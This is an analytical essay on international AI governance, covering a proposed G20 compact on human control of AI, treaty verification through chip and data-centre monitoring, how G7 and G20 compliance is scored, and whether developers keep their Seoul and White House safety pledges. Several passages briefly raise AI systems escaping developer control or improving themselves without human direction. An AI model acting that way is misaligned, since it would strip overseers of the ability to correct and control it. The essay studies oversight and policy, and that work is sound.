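Britain hopes to bring in the missing powers. It takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in September that he wanted to use it to broker a global agreement on AI. On 30 November he called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that the technology could soon start improving itself without human direction. The UK Prime Minister's Office (2026), in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, named the proposed agreement the Manchester Compact. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

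The G20 includes the United States, China, India and the EU, so a G20 compact could cover nearly all the frontier developers that the Paris Call missed. But the G20 decides by consensus, and its ministers' September principles contained nothing on loss of control. Burnham may get a demanding text or an American endorsement, but getting both will be hard. His best chance is probably disclosure of incidents, since the United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for it.

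Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A parliamentary committee had asked for a bill in September. One reason to wait is that companies would find it easier to follow a British law that matched an international standard. But Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and Parliament could impose duties on it without the consent of any other G20 member. If the negotiations are slow, waiting for them will leave Britain without a compact or a law in the meantime.

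### Objections to a treaty

Sceptics of a binding treaty on frontier AI usually say that nobody could verify it, that it would take too long, and that it would leave out the countries that matter. Earlier treaties lend some support to each objection.

| Treaty | Opened for signature | In force | How others can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | April 1972 | March 1975 | No inspectors |
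| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident | September 1986 | October 1986 | States report accidents themselves |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | September 1987 | January 1989 | Regular data reports; restrictions on trade with non-members |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | January 1993 | April 1997 | Permanent inspectorate |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | September 1996 | Not in force | Monitoring stations; inspections once in force |

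Verification is the most serious problem. The Soviet Union ratified the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, and the convention gave inspectors no power to uncover it. An AI programme could be easier to hide than a missile, because a company can copy a model onto a few disks, and a data centre that trains a dangerous model looks much like one that serves ordinary customers.

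Advocates reply that inspectors could monitor the hardware. Training a frontier model takes enormous amounts of electricity and many specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. States could declare their largest data centres, account for the chips they buy and let inspectors check what the machines are used for. These checks would probably detect a large undeclared training run, but they would be less reliable for detecting improvements that need little computing power or a company's internal use of a finished model. Inspectors might also learn commercial or military secrets, which gives even governments that comply a reason to refuse them entry.

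Two years after it opened for signature, the Council of Europe convention still had only one ratification. That looks like good evidence for the sceptics on speed, but the delay was not inevitable. After the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, governments took only five months to adopt a treaty on notifying one another of nuclear accidents, and it came into force a month later. They moved quickly because they were frightened, the duty was narrow and the treaty needed the consent of only three states.

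A treaty on AI incidents could follow that example. It would require a government to warn others when an AI system escaped its developer's control in a way that could harm them. The Paris Call's work on incident categories would supply some of the definitions. The treaty would disappoint the red-lines campaign because it would not ban anything, and a government could still conceal an embarrassing accident, but warnings that are now voluntary would become a legal duty.

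The absence of great powers is harder to fix by changing the text. Pause IA, a French protest group, recognised this when it called a march in Paris for 14 November to demand an international treaty, with a route from the American embassy to the Chinese one (Boero, 2026, *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris*). A treaty without those two countries would leave most of the world's AI computing power outside it.

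Negotiators can delay a treaty's entry into force until all the powers it needs have ratified it, but then any one of them can block it. The nuclear test ban cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and several, including the United States and China, have not. Negotiators can instead start without the holdouts and penalize them for staying out. Members of the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-damaging chemicals with countries that had not joined, which gave manufacturers there a reason to want their governments to join. A coalition on AI could likewise ban the sale of untested models in its markets. Nine countries might not have enough customers to influence an American developer, but the EU probably would. A sales ban would not cover a model that a company kept for its own use, and Washington could retaliate with tariffs or by restricting access to its models, as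 it did in June.

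## Do governments change law and policy after they sign?

Supporters of voluntary standards think governments do change law and policy after they sign, though slowly. In their view, officials adopt a shared definition, write a national strategy around shared principles and eventually bring a bill to parliament. Advocates of treaties think governments mostly commit to what they already planned to do and avoid burdensome commitments.

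Japan adopted the OECD AI Principles in 2019, launched the Hiroshima process as G7 chair in 2023 and passed an AI law in 2025. Supporters of voluntary standards see steady progress from principles to legislation, but treaty advocates would point out that the law has no penalties for companies.

Kirton (2025), in *G7 AI Governance*, makes the most optimistic claim, that whatever G7 leaders promise together, "their governments then do back home". Kirton directs the University of Toronto group that rates governments on their summit promises, so the claim rests on a long series of scores, but these need to be interpreted carefully. The wording of laws and national strategies offers some evidence that does not depend on the scores.

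### How the OECD's definition reached other laws

Lawmakers have copied the OECD's definition of an AI system more visibly than anything else in its Recommendation. The table compares the November 2023 version with Article 3 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024.

| Element | OECD | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| What it is | "a machine-based system" | The same |
| Autonomy | Systems "vary in their levels of autonomy" | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" |
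| Change after release | Systems also vary in "adaptiveness after deployment" | "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" |
| Aims | "for explicit or implicit objectives" | The same |
| Method | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | The same |
| Outputs | "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | The same, in the same order |
| Effect | "can influence physical or virtual environments" | The same |

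Five of the seven elements match word for word. The EU moved autonomy into the body of the definition, so a system with no autonomy falls outside the Act. The EU also made clear that a system can count as AI without changing after release.

The drafting history suggests that the match is deliberate. In April 2021 the European Commission proposed a definition built around a list of software techniques, though it already used the OECD's 2019 phrase "for a given set of human-defined objectives". In June 2023 the European Parliament dropped the list and wrote of a "machine-based system". Neither version contained the words about inferring from input how to generate outputs. The OECD adopted those words on 8 November 2023. EU negotiators reached a political agreement on the Act a month later, and the final text includes the same words. An explanatory paragraph at the start of the Act says that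 the definition should be "closely aligned with the work of international organisations working on AI".

The dated drafts, distinctive wording and stated reason all point to OECD influence on the Act, and together they are about as strong as such evidence gets. But the EU also influenced the OECD. The Commission's 2021 proposal listed "content" among the outputs of AI more than two years before the OECD did, and the Parliament was already using the phrase "explicit or implicit objectives" in June 2023. Many of the governments that negotiated the Act also belong to the OECD. They seem to have used it to agree on wording with the United States, Japan and other non-EU members, rather than simply adopting its text.

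Legislators elsewhere have borrowed from both the 2019 and the 2023 versions.

| Law or treaty | What it borrows | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| US National AI Initiative Act of 2020 | The 2019 definition, almost word for word | Federal agencies coordinate AI research; companies have no new duties |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | The 2023 definition, rearranged | Bans on some uses, duties that rise with risk, and fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover |
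| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | The 2023 definition, with "may influence" in place of "can influence" | States protect rights, largely by means they choose |
| Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024 | The 2023 definition, with the outputs in alphabetical order | Reasonable care to prevent high-risk systems from discriminating |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act, passed in December 2024 | Autonomy, adaptiveness, inference and effects on environments, in its own order | Notices to users, risk management for high-impact systems, and small fines |

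These laws apply to much the same systems but ask for very different things.

American policy is the clearest example. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the definition in the 2020 Act, which has the OECD's wording, and required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, ending the reporting duty. Three days later he issued his own order on removing barriers to AI, which used the same definition.

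The same definition can cover different systems in different jurisdictions. In February 2025 the European Commission issued guidelines that exclude basic data processing and some simple prediction tools from the Act's definition, but courts in Colorado and South Korea do not have to follow them. Japan, a founding adherent, did not use the OECD's text. Its 2025 law describes AI as technology that substitutes for human cognitive abilities.

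Researchers have also used the OECD's definition to decide which policies to count. *2021 G20 Rome Summit Final Compliance Report* (Dawe, Dobson and Ignatov, 2022) used the 2019 version, and *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra, 2024) used the 2023 version.

Supporters of voluntary standards are right that a non-binding text changed the wording of binding laws within months. But governments gave up almost no money or power by adopting a shared definition of AI. Treaty advocates are complaining about steps that would require governments to give up money or power.

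### What 74 national strategies have in common

In a national AI strategy, a government states what it wants from AI and how it plans to get it. If the international principles had shaped policy, these strategies should have grown more alike in the areas the principles cover.

Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, looked for a national AI strategy in each of 205 countries, including some outside the UN, and found that 95 had published one. They excluded documents that were not public or not in English and counted updated strategies separately, which gave them 74 strategies from somewhat fewer countries. They read each strategy for its goals, approaches and principles, marked each element as present or absent, and recorded the supporting passage.

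| Element | Strategies, out of 74 |
|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 |
| Building national capacity | 61 |
| Becoming an AI leader | 59 |
| Human dignity; diversity and inclusion | Fewer than 35 |
| Public consultation; a focus on laws and regulation | Fewer than 30 |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 |
| National security as a goal | 15 |

Ninety-two per cent of the strategies endorse ethical use, and 31% make human rights a goal. Faveri and Bhasin warn of "ethics washing", in which governments adopt ethical language without commitments to put it into practice. The OECD found a similar pattern among its adherents, whose strategies gave priority to research and skills. A government pays for research because it wants the results. Far fewer strategies plan to consult the public or regulate companies, which takes political effort.

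A strategy could still include little regulation because the government regulates elsewhere. Faveri and Bhasin note, for example, that counts for national security may be low only because defence ministries write their own AI plans. They also counted intentions, so a country that promised ethical AI in 2019 and did nothing about it scores the same as one that set up a regulator.

The evidence does not establish that the OECD caused the near-unanimity on ethics, although its principles were the first that governments agreed on. Only eight of the 74 strategies date from 2017 or 2018, clearly before the OECD's text, and these are too few to show what governments would have written without the OECD. Another 48 date from 2020 or later. Mentions of explainability and reliability, both close to OECD principles, increased after 2020, which is consistent with OECD influence. However, the study compares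 raw totals by year, and it acknowledges that this can mislead because the number of strategies varied a great deal, from three in 2017 to 18 in 2019.

Faveri and Bhasin suggest a rival explanation, that later strategies followed the early ones from Canada, China and Finland, all published in 2017. Officials may have copied those strategies, hired the same consultants, or decided that a strategy in favour of unethical AI would be hard to defend. Faveri and Bhasin did not compare adherents to the OECD Principles with other countries, and they left the causes of convergence to later research.

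Its comparison of regions is more relevant to the dispute between voluntary standards and binding rules. Faveri and Bhasin checked how closely national strategies in the African Union, the EU and the Nordic-Baltic countries matched their region's strategy.

- African strategies matched most closely, on growth, ethical use and data protection. The African Union cannot compel its members to follow its strategy, so this favours the voluntary view. Faveri and Bhasin think that governments with few AI specialists used the regional text as a template.
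- EU members agreed closely with Brussels on economic aims and regulation, and much less on diversity and inclusion. The agreement was strong where the EU has binding law, as treaty advocates would expect.
- Nordic and Baltic strategies shared broad ethical values with their regional text but differed on goals and methods. Faveri and Bhasin describe that text as closer to a declaration of values than a working plan.

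The African Union adopted its strategy in July 2024, and Nigeria's, one of the study's examples, dates from the same year, so the African result may partly reflect governments drafting the regional and national texts side by side. Still, the contrast between the African and Nordic-Baltic cases suggests that a non-binding text influences national plans more when it is detailed and the governments reading it need help. If so, the toolkits and guidance that the OECD has since built around its Principles are more likely to influence national plans than the Principles themselves, which are deliberately broad.

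### How the Toronto researchers score governments

The G7 Research Group and its sister, the G20 Research Group, both at the University of Toronto, have made the most systematic attempt to check whether governments keep their summit promises. The G7 group has published ratings every year since 1996. After each summit, researchers split the leaders' texts into separate commitments and choose some to follow. Analysts then search public sources for what each member did between that summit and the next.

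Each member receives one of three scores for each commitment: +1 for full or nearly full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or acting against the commitment. The researchers average the members' scores and usually convert the average into a percentage. *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* (Wu and Kaur, 2025) gives the formula as P = 50 × (S + 1), where S is the score and P is the percentage.

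The conversion makes the results look better than many readers will realise. Suppose all eight G7 members, counting the EU, start a promised programme and none finishes it. Each scores 0, so the average is 0 and the percentage is 50 × (0 + 1), or 50%. The G7 would also get 50% if four members did everything and the other four did nothing. It would get 0% only if every member failed completely.

At the Kananaskis summit in Canada in June 2025, for example, G7 leaders promised to sustain investment in programmes that help small firms adopt AI. The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) rated six members +1, for full compliance, and the other two, Japan and the United States, 0, for partial compliance. The average is 6 ÷ 8, or +0.75, which converts to 87.5% and appears as 88%. This figure is an average of the ratings and does not mean that governments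 did 88% of what they promised.

### The scores for AI commitments

G7 leaders first made commitments on AI at Charlevoix in 2018. The researchers have since published these scores for AI commitments:

| Summit | Commitment | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Charlevoix, 2018 | Promote training and reskilling for new jobs | 75% |
| Biarritz, 2019 | Keep exploring ways to share AI research and good practice | 100% |
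| Cornwall, 2021 | Aim to rally partners around a human-centred approach to AI | 94% |
| Hiroshima, 2023 | One of six commitments on AI governance | 100% |
| Apulia, 2024 | Work to ensure that AI fosters inclusion and equal opportunities at work | 94% |
| Kananaskis, 2025 | Sustain investment in AI adoption by small firms | 88% |
| Kananaskis, 2025 | Adopt AI to help build secure and affordable energy systems | 88% |

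Kirton's claim that governments deliver is based on an average score of 92% for AI, against 78% for all G7 subjects. The 92% covers only the first four commitments in the table. It omits the 94% for Apulia, which the group had published six months earlier, but adding that score and the two from Kananaskis lowers the average only to 91%. The small number of scores is a bigger problem, since G7 leaders had made 127 commitments on AI and quantum technology by the end of 2025, by Kirton's count.

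Scott's *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation* reports a lower average of 74% for a broader set of 22 commitments across digital subjects, with the United Kingdom highest at 90% and Italy lowest at 51%. At least one of the paper's figures must be wrong, however. It gives 72% as the lowest score for any year, and reports 100% for 2000, 97% for 2023 and 94% for 2024. Even if each of those three years contributed only one commitment, the other 19 would have to average about 70%, less than the reported minimum, for the overall average to be 74%. The digital average may still be lower than the AI one, but the exact gap is unreliable.

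The country scores for the three most recent results are consistent with the published averages. The Apulia column comes from the *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025).

| Member | AI and work, 2024 | AI for small firms, 2025 | AI for energy, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| France | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Germany | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Italy | +1 | +1 | +1 |
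| Japan | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| United States | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| European Union | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Average | +0.88 (94%) | +0.75 (88%) | +0.75 (88%) |

Because there are only eight members and three possible scores, one analyst's decision can change the result noticeably. The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Interim Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen 2026), which covers the period to December 2025, scored the energy commitment at 81%. By June the score had reached 88% because France rose from 0 to +1. Differences of six percentage points between years or subjects therefore mean very little.

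### Two G20 promises, one easy and one harder

The G20's scores depend heavily on how much its leaders promised. At New Delhi in 2023, they said they would promote international cooperation on AI and further discussions on its governance. Raina and Batra gave +1 to all 20 members, including Russia, China and the United States, for an overall score of 100%.

Argentina's entry, for example, counts a seminar on web accessibility and AI and a regional conference on digital sovereignty. It also counts the UN General Assembly's March 2024 resolution on AI, adopted by consensus, and Argentina's decision to join a group of countries that support the Hiroshima process. The leaders had promised to talk about AI, which would have been hard to avoid in the busiest year of AI diplomacy so far.

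In Rome in 2021, G20 members had promised to advance the implementation of the G20 AI Principles while considering the needs of small firms and start-ups. Dawe and colleagues applied a stricter test to this promise, giving full marks (+1) only for strong action in all five areas of national policy that the principles cover, from research funding to international cooperation. Declarations and attendance at meetings did not count as strong action. Ten members received +1, nine received 0 and South Africa received −1, for an average of +0.45, or 73%.

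These scores also allow a rough comparison that the study of national strategies did not make. In 2021, 13 of the G20's 19 countries had formally joined the OECD AI Principles, while the other six had only welcomed the G20's version. The 13 adherents averaged +0.54, or 77%. The other six averaged +0.17, or 58%. (The EU, which scored +1, had not yet joined the OECD text and is in neither group.)

The adherents scored higher, but the gap is fragile. If South Africa had received partial credit, the non-adherents' average would have been 67%. China and India passed without adhering, while Canada and Germany, both founding adherents, received only partial credit. The adherents were also richer on average and had more money for research and digital infrastructure, so they might have done better even without the OECD principles. The test covered only the economic half of the principles and did not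 measure whether governments protected rights or made AI systems safer.

None of the 13 commitments that Wu and Kaur assessed from the G20 leaders' next summit, in Rio de Janeiro in 2024, was about AI, but the results show what can happen to a promise after an election. The United States agreed to the Rio declaration under President Biden and had to carry it out mostly under President Trump. It scored 27%, the lowest of any member. On the commitments that Trump himself agreed to at Kananaskis seven months later, it scored 73%. The subjects differed, and the Rio list included climate, biodiversity and gender equality, which Trump's administration opposed. Governments seem to keep non-binding commitments while they still agree with them, but a new government that disagrees seems to face little restraint.

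### Why a high score is weak evidence of influence

Scores of 88% or 94% are not automatic under this method. A Kananaskis promise to develop a roadmap for critical minerals markets scored 31%, and the American result for Rio was worse. It is therefore fair to conclude that G7 governments usually act in line with what they have said about AI, but it is much less clear whether they do so because they said it.

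The researchers scored 20 of the 148 commitments from Kananaskis. They try to choose a representative set, according to the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026), which both Toronto groups use. The secondary criteria include whether members can comply to some degree within a year and whether analysts can find reliable information. These criteria suit volunteers with limited time, but they favour promises that governments can keep quickly and publicly. Kirton counted 47 commitments in the Kananaskis leaders' statement on AI, eight of which recognised any risk. The researchers scored two of the 47, both about adopting more AI.

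None of the seven AI commitments that the G7 researchers have scored required a government to test a frontier model or restrict what a company could build. The scoring rules can also make an undemanding commitment easier to meet. For the Apulia commitment on AI and work, a member needed four "strong actions" of any size, and funding research or working with universities counted. A large government that makes frequent announcements will have four that qualify in most years. Canada's entry lists more than twenty items, including support for a telecommunications company's 5G project and for a start-up that monitors avalanches with drones.

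The groups describe themselves as networks of scholars, students and professionals, and volunteers produce the G7 reports. Their reports show inexperience in places. The rule for scoring a member −1 on the Rome commitment applies if it "has not taken any or at least one strong action", which makes no sense as written. The G7 team took its definition of AI for the Apulia report from the Cambridge Dictionary, while the G20 team used the OECD's.

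A more serious problem is that analysts depend on what governments publish. Under the manual, they must score −1 if they find no evidence, so a country that acts without publicity, or reports in a language that few analysts read, may lose marks. That could help explain why the EU, Canada and the United Kingdom led the Kananaskis ranking and Japan came last, but not why the United States did no better than France. The reports do cite a source for every action, and the groups, which are among the few bodies that check these promises, invite corrections and change scores when new evidence arrives.

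The most important objection in this dispute is that a score records what a government did after a summit, but nobody knows what it would have done without one. The manual does not require "strict causality" between the promise and the action, and it says that without detailed tracing of decisions, nobody can assume that the summit was the full cause. A member that had already done everything a commitment asks can receive full marks for not reversing it.

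The reports often count measures that came before the promise, or so soon after it that they are unlikely to have resulted from it. Canada's entry for Apulia counts its AI safety institute, which was funded from a budget presented in April 2024, two months before the summit. Argentina's entry for Rome begins with two grant programmes dated 1 November 2021, the day after the summit ended, so they must have been designed earlier. The G7's own account has the same weakness. *Implementing the G7 AI Adoption Roadmap*, a page from Canada's industry ministry, ISED, presents members' "existing and planned" AI investments as the way they are carrying out the Kananaskis promises.

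Near-uniform results make the problem worse. After the Hiroshima summit, every G7 member's average compliance score across all subjects was between 93% and 98%, according to the G7 Research Group. Without a group of low scorers to compare with the high scorers, there is no way to learn what led governments to comply.

### What data would settle the question

The easiest improvement would be to score countries that never made the promise. Analysts could apply the Apulia test to Australia, Spain and South Korea for the same months, and to the G7 members themselves for the year before the summit. If Australia also produced four strong actions on AI and work, the 94% would not be evidence of the G7's influence. Kirton's claim would have support if the G7 members did clearly more than the other countries and more than they had done a year earlier.

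Researchers could also study countries that joined the OECD Principles late. Saudi Arabia joined in June 2025. Three years earlier, it had received 0 on the Rome commitment, as had Indonesia and Russia, which had not joined the Principles. Researchers could repeat the Rome test on all three and see whether Saudi policy changed faster after it joined. One country would be weak evidence, and Saudi Arabia may have joined because it was already expanding its AI policy. Comparing each of ten or more late joiners with similar countries that stayed out would provide stronger evidence.

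Such studies would need better measures than a count of announcements. Before looking at any results, researchers could grade each commitment by how much money or political support it would require from a government, then draw a random sample from every grade. Two analysts could independently score each country without being told whether it had signed. Supporters of voluntary standards would have their best evidence if signatories moved ahead on the demanding commitments as well as the easy ones.

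A public archive of dated drafts, with ministries' explanations of each change, would be the most useful record for tracing influence on laws. The history of the AI Act's definition of AI is persuasive because such documents exist. Nobody has assembled a similar record for the duties in national AI laws, such as testing before release or reporting incidents, where influence would matter more.

The treaty advocates' claim also needs testing, and the Council of Europe's convention may eventually make that possible. Once it is in force, researchers could compare the states that have ratified it with those that have only signed. If only the ratifying states create remedies for people harmed by AI, that would suggest that binding force matters, provided that researchers can show those states were not already planning them.

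## Do companies keep the pledges they make through these forums?

Governments also use forums to get promises from companies they have not regulated. A prime minister who cannot pass an AI law this year may still be able to get developers to sign a pledge before a summit. The forum then changes how companies build AI without legislation, provided they keep the pledge. If they break it, the public has neither the promised safety measures nor a law, and the pledge may have made the law seem less urgent.

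Four developers agreed at Bletchley Park to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had still not given Britain's AI Safety Institute access for this testing, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

### What the companies promised in Seoul

A month later, Britain and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The table follows AGORA's archived copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

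| Subject | What the companies promised | Where the wording leaves room |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess the risks of frontier models before deployment, and before and during training | Assessment around training only "as appropriate" |
| Thresholds | Define when a severe risk would be intolerable, explain the choice and give examples | Each company sets its own |
| Safeguards | Explain how they will keep risks below the thresholds | The company chooses the safeguards |
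| Stopping | Not develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards cannot keep its risks below the thresholds | The company judges whether they can |
| Accountability | Assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources | No definition of "sufficient" |
| Transparency | Report publicly on how they are carrying out the commitments | They may withhold some risky or commercially sensitive details |

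The companies also agreed to show how they had done this by publishing a safety framework, focused on severe risks, before the Paris summit of February 2025.

The promise to stop is the most demanding. Suppose a company's framework rules out releasing any model that could guide an untrained person through making a nerve agent. Tests then show that a new model can do this despite the company's filters. The company must withhold the model, even if a competitor is about to release something similar. But the company itself set the threshold, ran the tests and decided whether the filters worked.

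The commitments gave governments a small role. Companies were to set thresholds with input from their home governments "as appropriate", and to give trusted bodies, such as those governments, details they could not publish. Where no law required such disclosure, governments could not otherwise have demanded these details.

The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the 16 original signatories, which include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Samsung and France's Mistral. The American companies Magic and Nvidia and the Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax joined later. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records additions to the list on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened.

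### Who published a framework

The promise to publish a framework is the easiest to check, because anyone can look for the framework on the company's website. METR, a non-profit that studies the risks of frontier models, keeps a list of published policies. The list had twelve by March 2025, a month after the deadline, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and still had twelve in December 2025.

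The other eight signatories had not kept the promise. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu AI and the United Arab Emirates' Technology Innovation Institute. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counted neither as a framework for severe risks.

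Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) report the same total in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, which first appeared in November 2025, and note that none of the three Chinese signatories had published. They cite METR's list, so their figure does not independently confirm it.

The commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A smaller developer could argue that it had no frontier model to write about, but then it would be unclear why it signed. When Zhipu signed, its chief executive, Peng Zhang, called robust safety measures "imperative".

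Chinese developers have also made promises at home. According to Zhang and colleagues, 17 of them, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed a set of safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance in December 2024, and five more signed an updated version in July 2025. These companies pledged to assess models before release, but a survey by the Beijing group Concordia AI found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published their risk evaluation results.

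The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) provides more recent evidence on nine companies. The institute gathered public documents up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a questionnaire, which five completed. Seven outside experts then graded the companies on 37 indicators in six areas.

| Company | Seoul commitments | Safety framework | Grade for frameworks | Hiroshima report | EU code of practice |
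|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Published | B− | Filed | Signed |
| OpenAI | Signed | Published | C+ | Filed | Signed |
| Google DeepMind | Signed | Published | C | Filed | Signed |
| Meta | Signed | Published | C− | None | Declined |
| xAI | Signed | Published | D | None | Safety chapter only |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | Signed | None | D− | None | No public position |
| Mistral | Signed | None | F | None | Signed |
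| Alibaba Cloud | Not signed | None | D− | None | No public position |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | None | F | None | No public position |

Mistral and Z.ai were nearly 16 months late. The index does not cover the other six companies on METR's list, so some of them may have published a framework in 2026.

The experts' grades are judgements, and the institute campaigns for stronger action on AI risk. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several of the graders share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose users can build in the safety controls they need. That may be a fair complaint about the grade, but it does not explain why Mistral has not published a framework. Meta published one, and it was releasing open models when it signed the same commitments.

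### What the frameworks commit companies to

A company can publish a framework that falls well short of the Seoul text. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria for identifying, assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. These scores measure only the written frameworks, and a company may do more or less in practice.

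The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found gaps in how companies had carried out specific Seoul promises. Signatories promised to set out the steps they would take if a model crossed a threshold, but xAI's framework has no procedure for how a breach would affect the decision to deploy. They also promised to assign responsibilities, but it is unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement, and OpenAI's leadership can overrule its safety advisory group.

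Companies have weakened their promises to pause more than their other pledges. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all diluted or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. Anthropic changed its policy in February 2026. Zhang and colleagues report that it cited collective action problems, meaning the difficulty of stopping alone while rivals carry on. Treaty advocates make the same argument against voluntary pledges.

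This may not break the Seoul commitments, which allow a company's approach to "evolve" if the company explains the change publicly, as Anthropic did. But the promise not to deploy a model above the threshold has no exception for competition. A company that released such a model because a rival had done so would break that promise, even if it had openly revised its policy beforehand.

The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a similar pattern in individual releases. The group, which tracks companies' safety policies, found that companies seemed to set aside their commitments when these conflicted with releasing a model.

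Other promises are almost impossible to check from outside. For example, the signatories agreed to work towards sharing information. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, announced that its members had shared information about threats, weaknesses and worrying capabilities. It did not say which companies had shared information or what kinds of incident they had covered.

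### The Hiroshima process

The G7 took a broader approach than the Seoul summit. Under Japan's presidency, its members issued guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI on 30 October 2023. Both build on the OECD AI Principles. The code has eleven points:

1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life.
2. Look for weaknesses, incidents and misuse after release.
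3. Publish what systems can and cannot do, and which uses are appropriate.
4. Share information and report incidents to other developers, governments and the public.
5. Adopt and disclose policies for governing AI and managing its risks.
6. Invest in physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders.
7. Develop ways for users to recognise AI-generated content.
8. Fund research on reducing risks to safety and society.
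9. Give priority to systems that help with problems such as climate change and disease.
10. Support international technical standards.
11. Control the quality of training data, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

Much of this overlaps with the Seoul commitments, but the code does not require companies to set thresholds in advance. Companies also did not sign the code the way they signed the Seoul text, so at first nobody had a list of those that had promised to follow it.

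The OECD filled part of that gap at the G7's request. At the Paris summit in February 2025, it launched a voluntary reporting framework in which organisations answer a standard set of questions and the OECD publishes their answers. The questions cover seven themes, from identifying risks to labelling AI-generated content.

Twenty-five reports appeared in 2025, and organisations submitted another 31 between June and September 2026, according to *Inside AI risk management* (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had filed reports by June 2026. Meta, xAI and Mistral had not, although all three are based in G7 countries.

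In late May 2026 the OECD launched a second version of the framework, which has simpler questions and covers AI agents. Several questions now combine tick boxes with space for an explanation, so readers can count how many organisations report a practice and see how they apply it. The OECD also wanted more small firms and companies that use other developers' models to take part, so a rise in the number of reports may not mean that more frontier developers are reporting.

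The answers on agents are an example of what the reports contain. *Governing agentic AI* (Russo and Choi, 2026) found that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy agents. Twenty of the 26 described specific ways of identifying the risks. Only eight assessed the whole system, including the model and the tools, data and other systems an agent could reach. One very small company checks what each AI tool "could do without human action".

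That information is useful because an agent with access to a company's email can do damage that a test of the model alone would miss. A regulator could read the eight fuller answers and ask other companies why they do less. But the figures are self-reported, so a company that reports doing risk assessments but does them badly looks much the same in the totals as one that does them well.

The framework also overlaps with European law. CeSIA, the French safety centre, compared the new questions with the EU's AI Act and its accompanying code of practice for general-purpose models. *Bridging frameworks* (Ségerie and Salter, 2026) reports that 80% of the questions refer to matters the EU rules cover, and that 58% of those, or about 46% of all the questions, show strong or partial alignment. A company can reuse evidence it prepared for the EU, which makes a report easier to write, but some reports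 may then describe what the law already required.

The work has continued even though G7 leaders did not mention the Hiroshima process in their texts at Évian. The OECD will use the reports it receives by 15 January 2027 in its next analysis.

### A comparison: the promises to the White House

An older set of pledges has been audited more systematically. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight commitments from 15 companies, and Apple joined in July 2024. Their subjects included security, watermarking, research on risks to society, and testing by teams that try to make a model misbehave.

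*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company got a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

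Companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple scored lowest with 13%.

| Promise | Result |
|---|---|
| Report what models can do | All 16 companies |
| Watermark or label AI-generated audio and images | 92% on average, or 84% among the eight companies that make such models |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% on average |
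| Protect model weights | 17% on average; 11 companies scored zero |
| Share information with governments | Two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic |

(Wang and colleagues give the figure for protecting weights as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results. The scores they report for individual companies fit 17%.)

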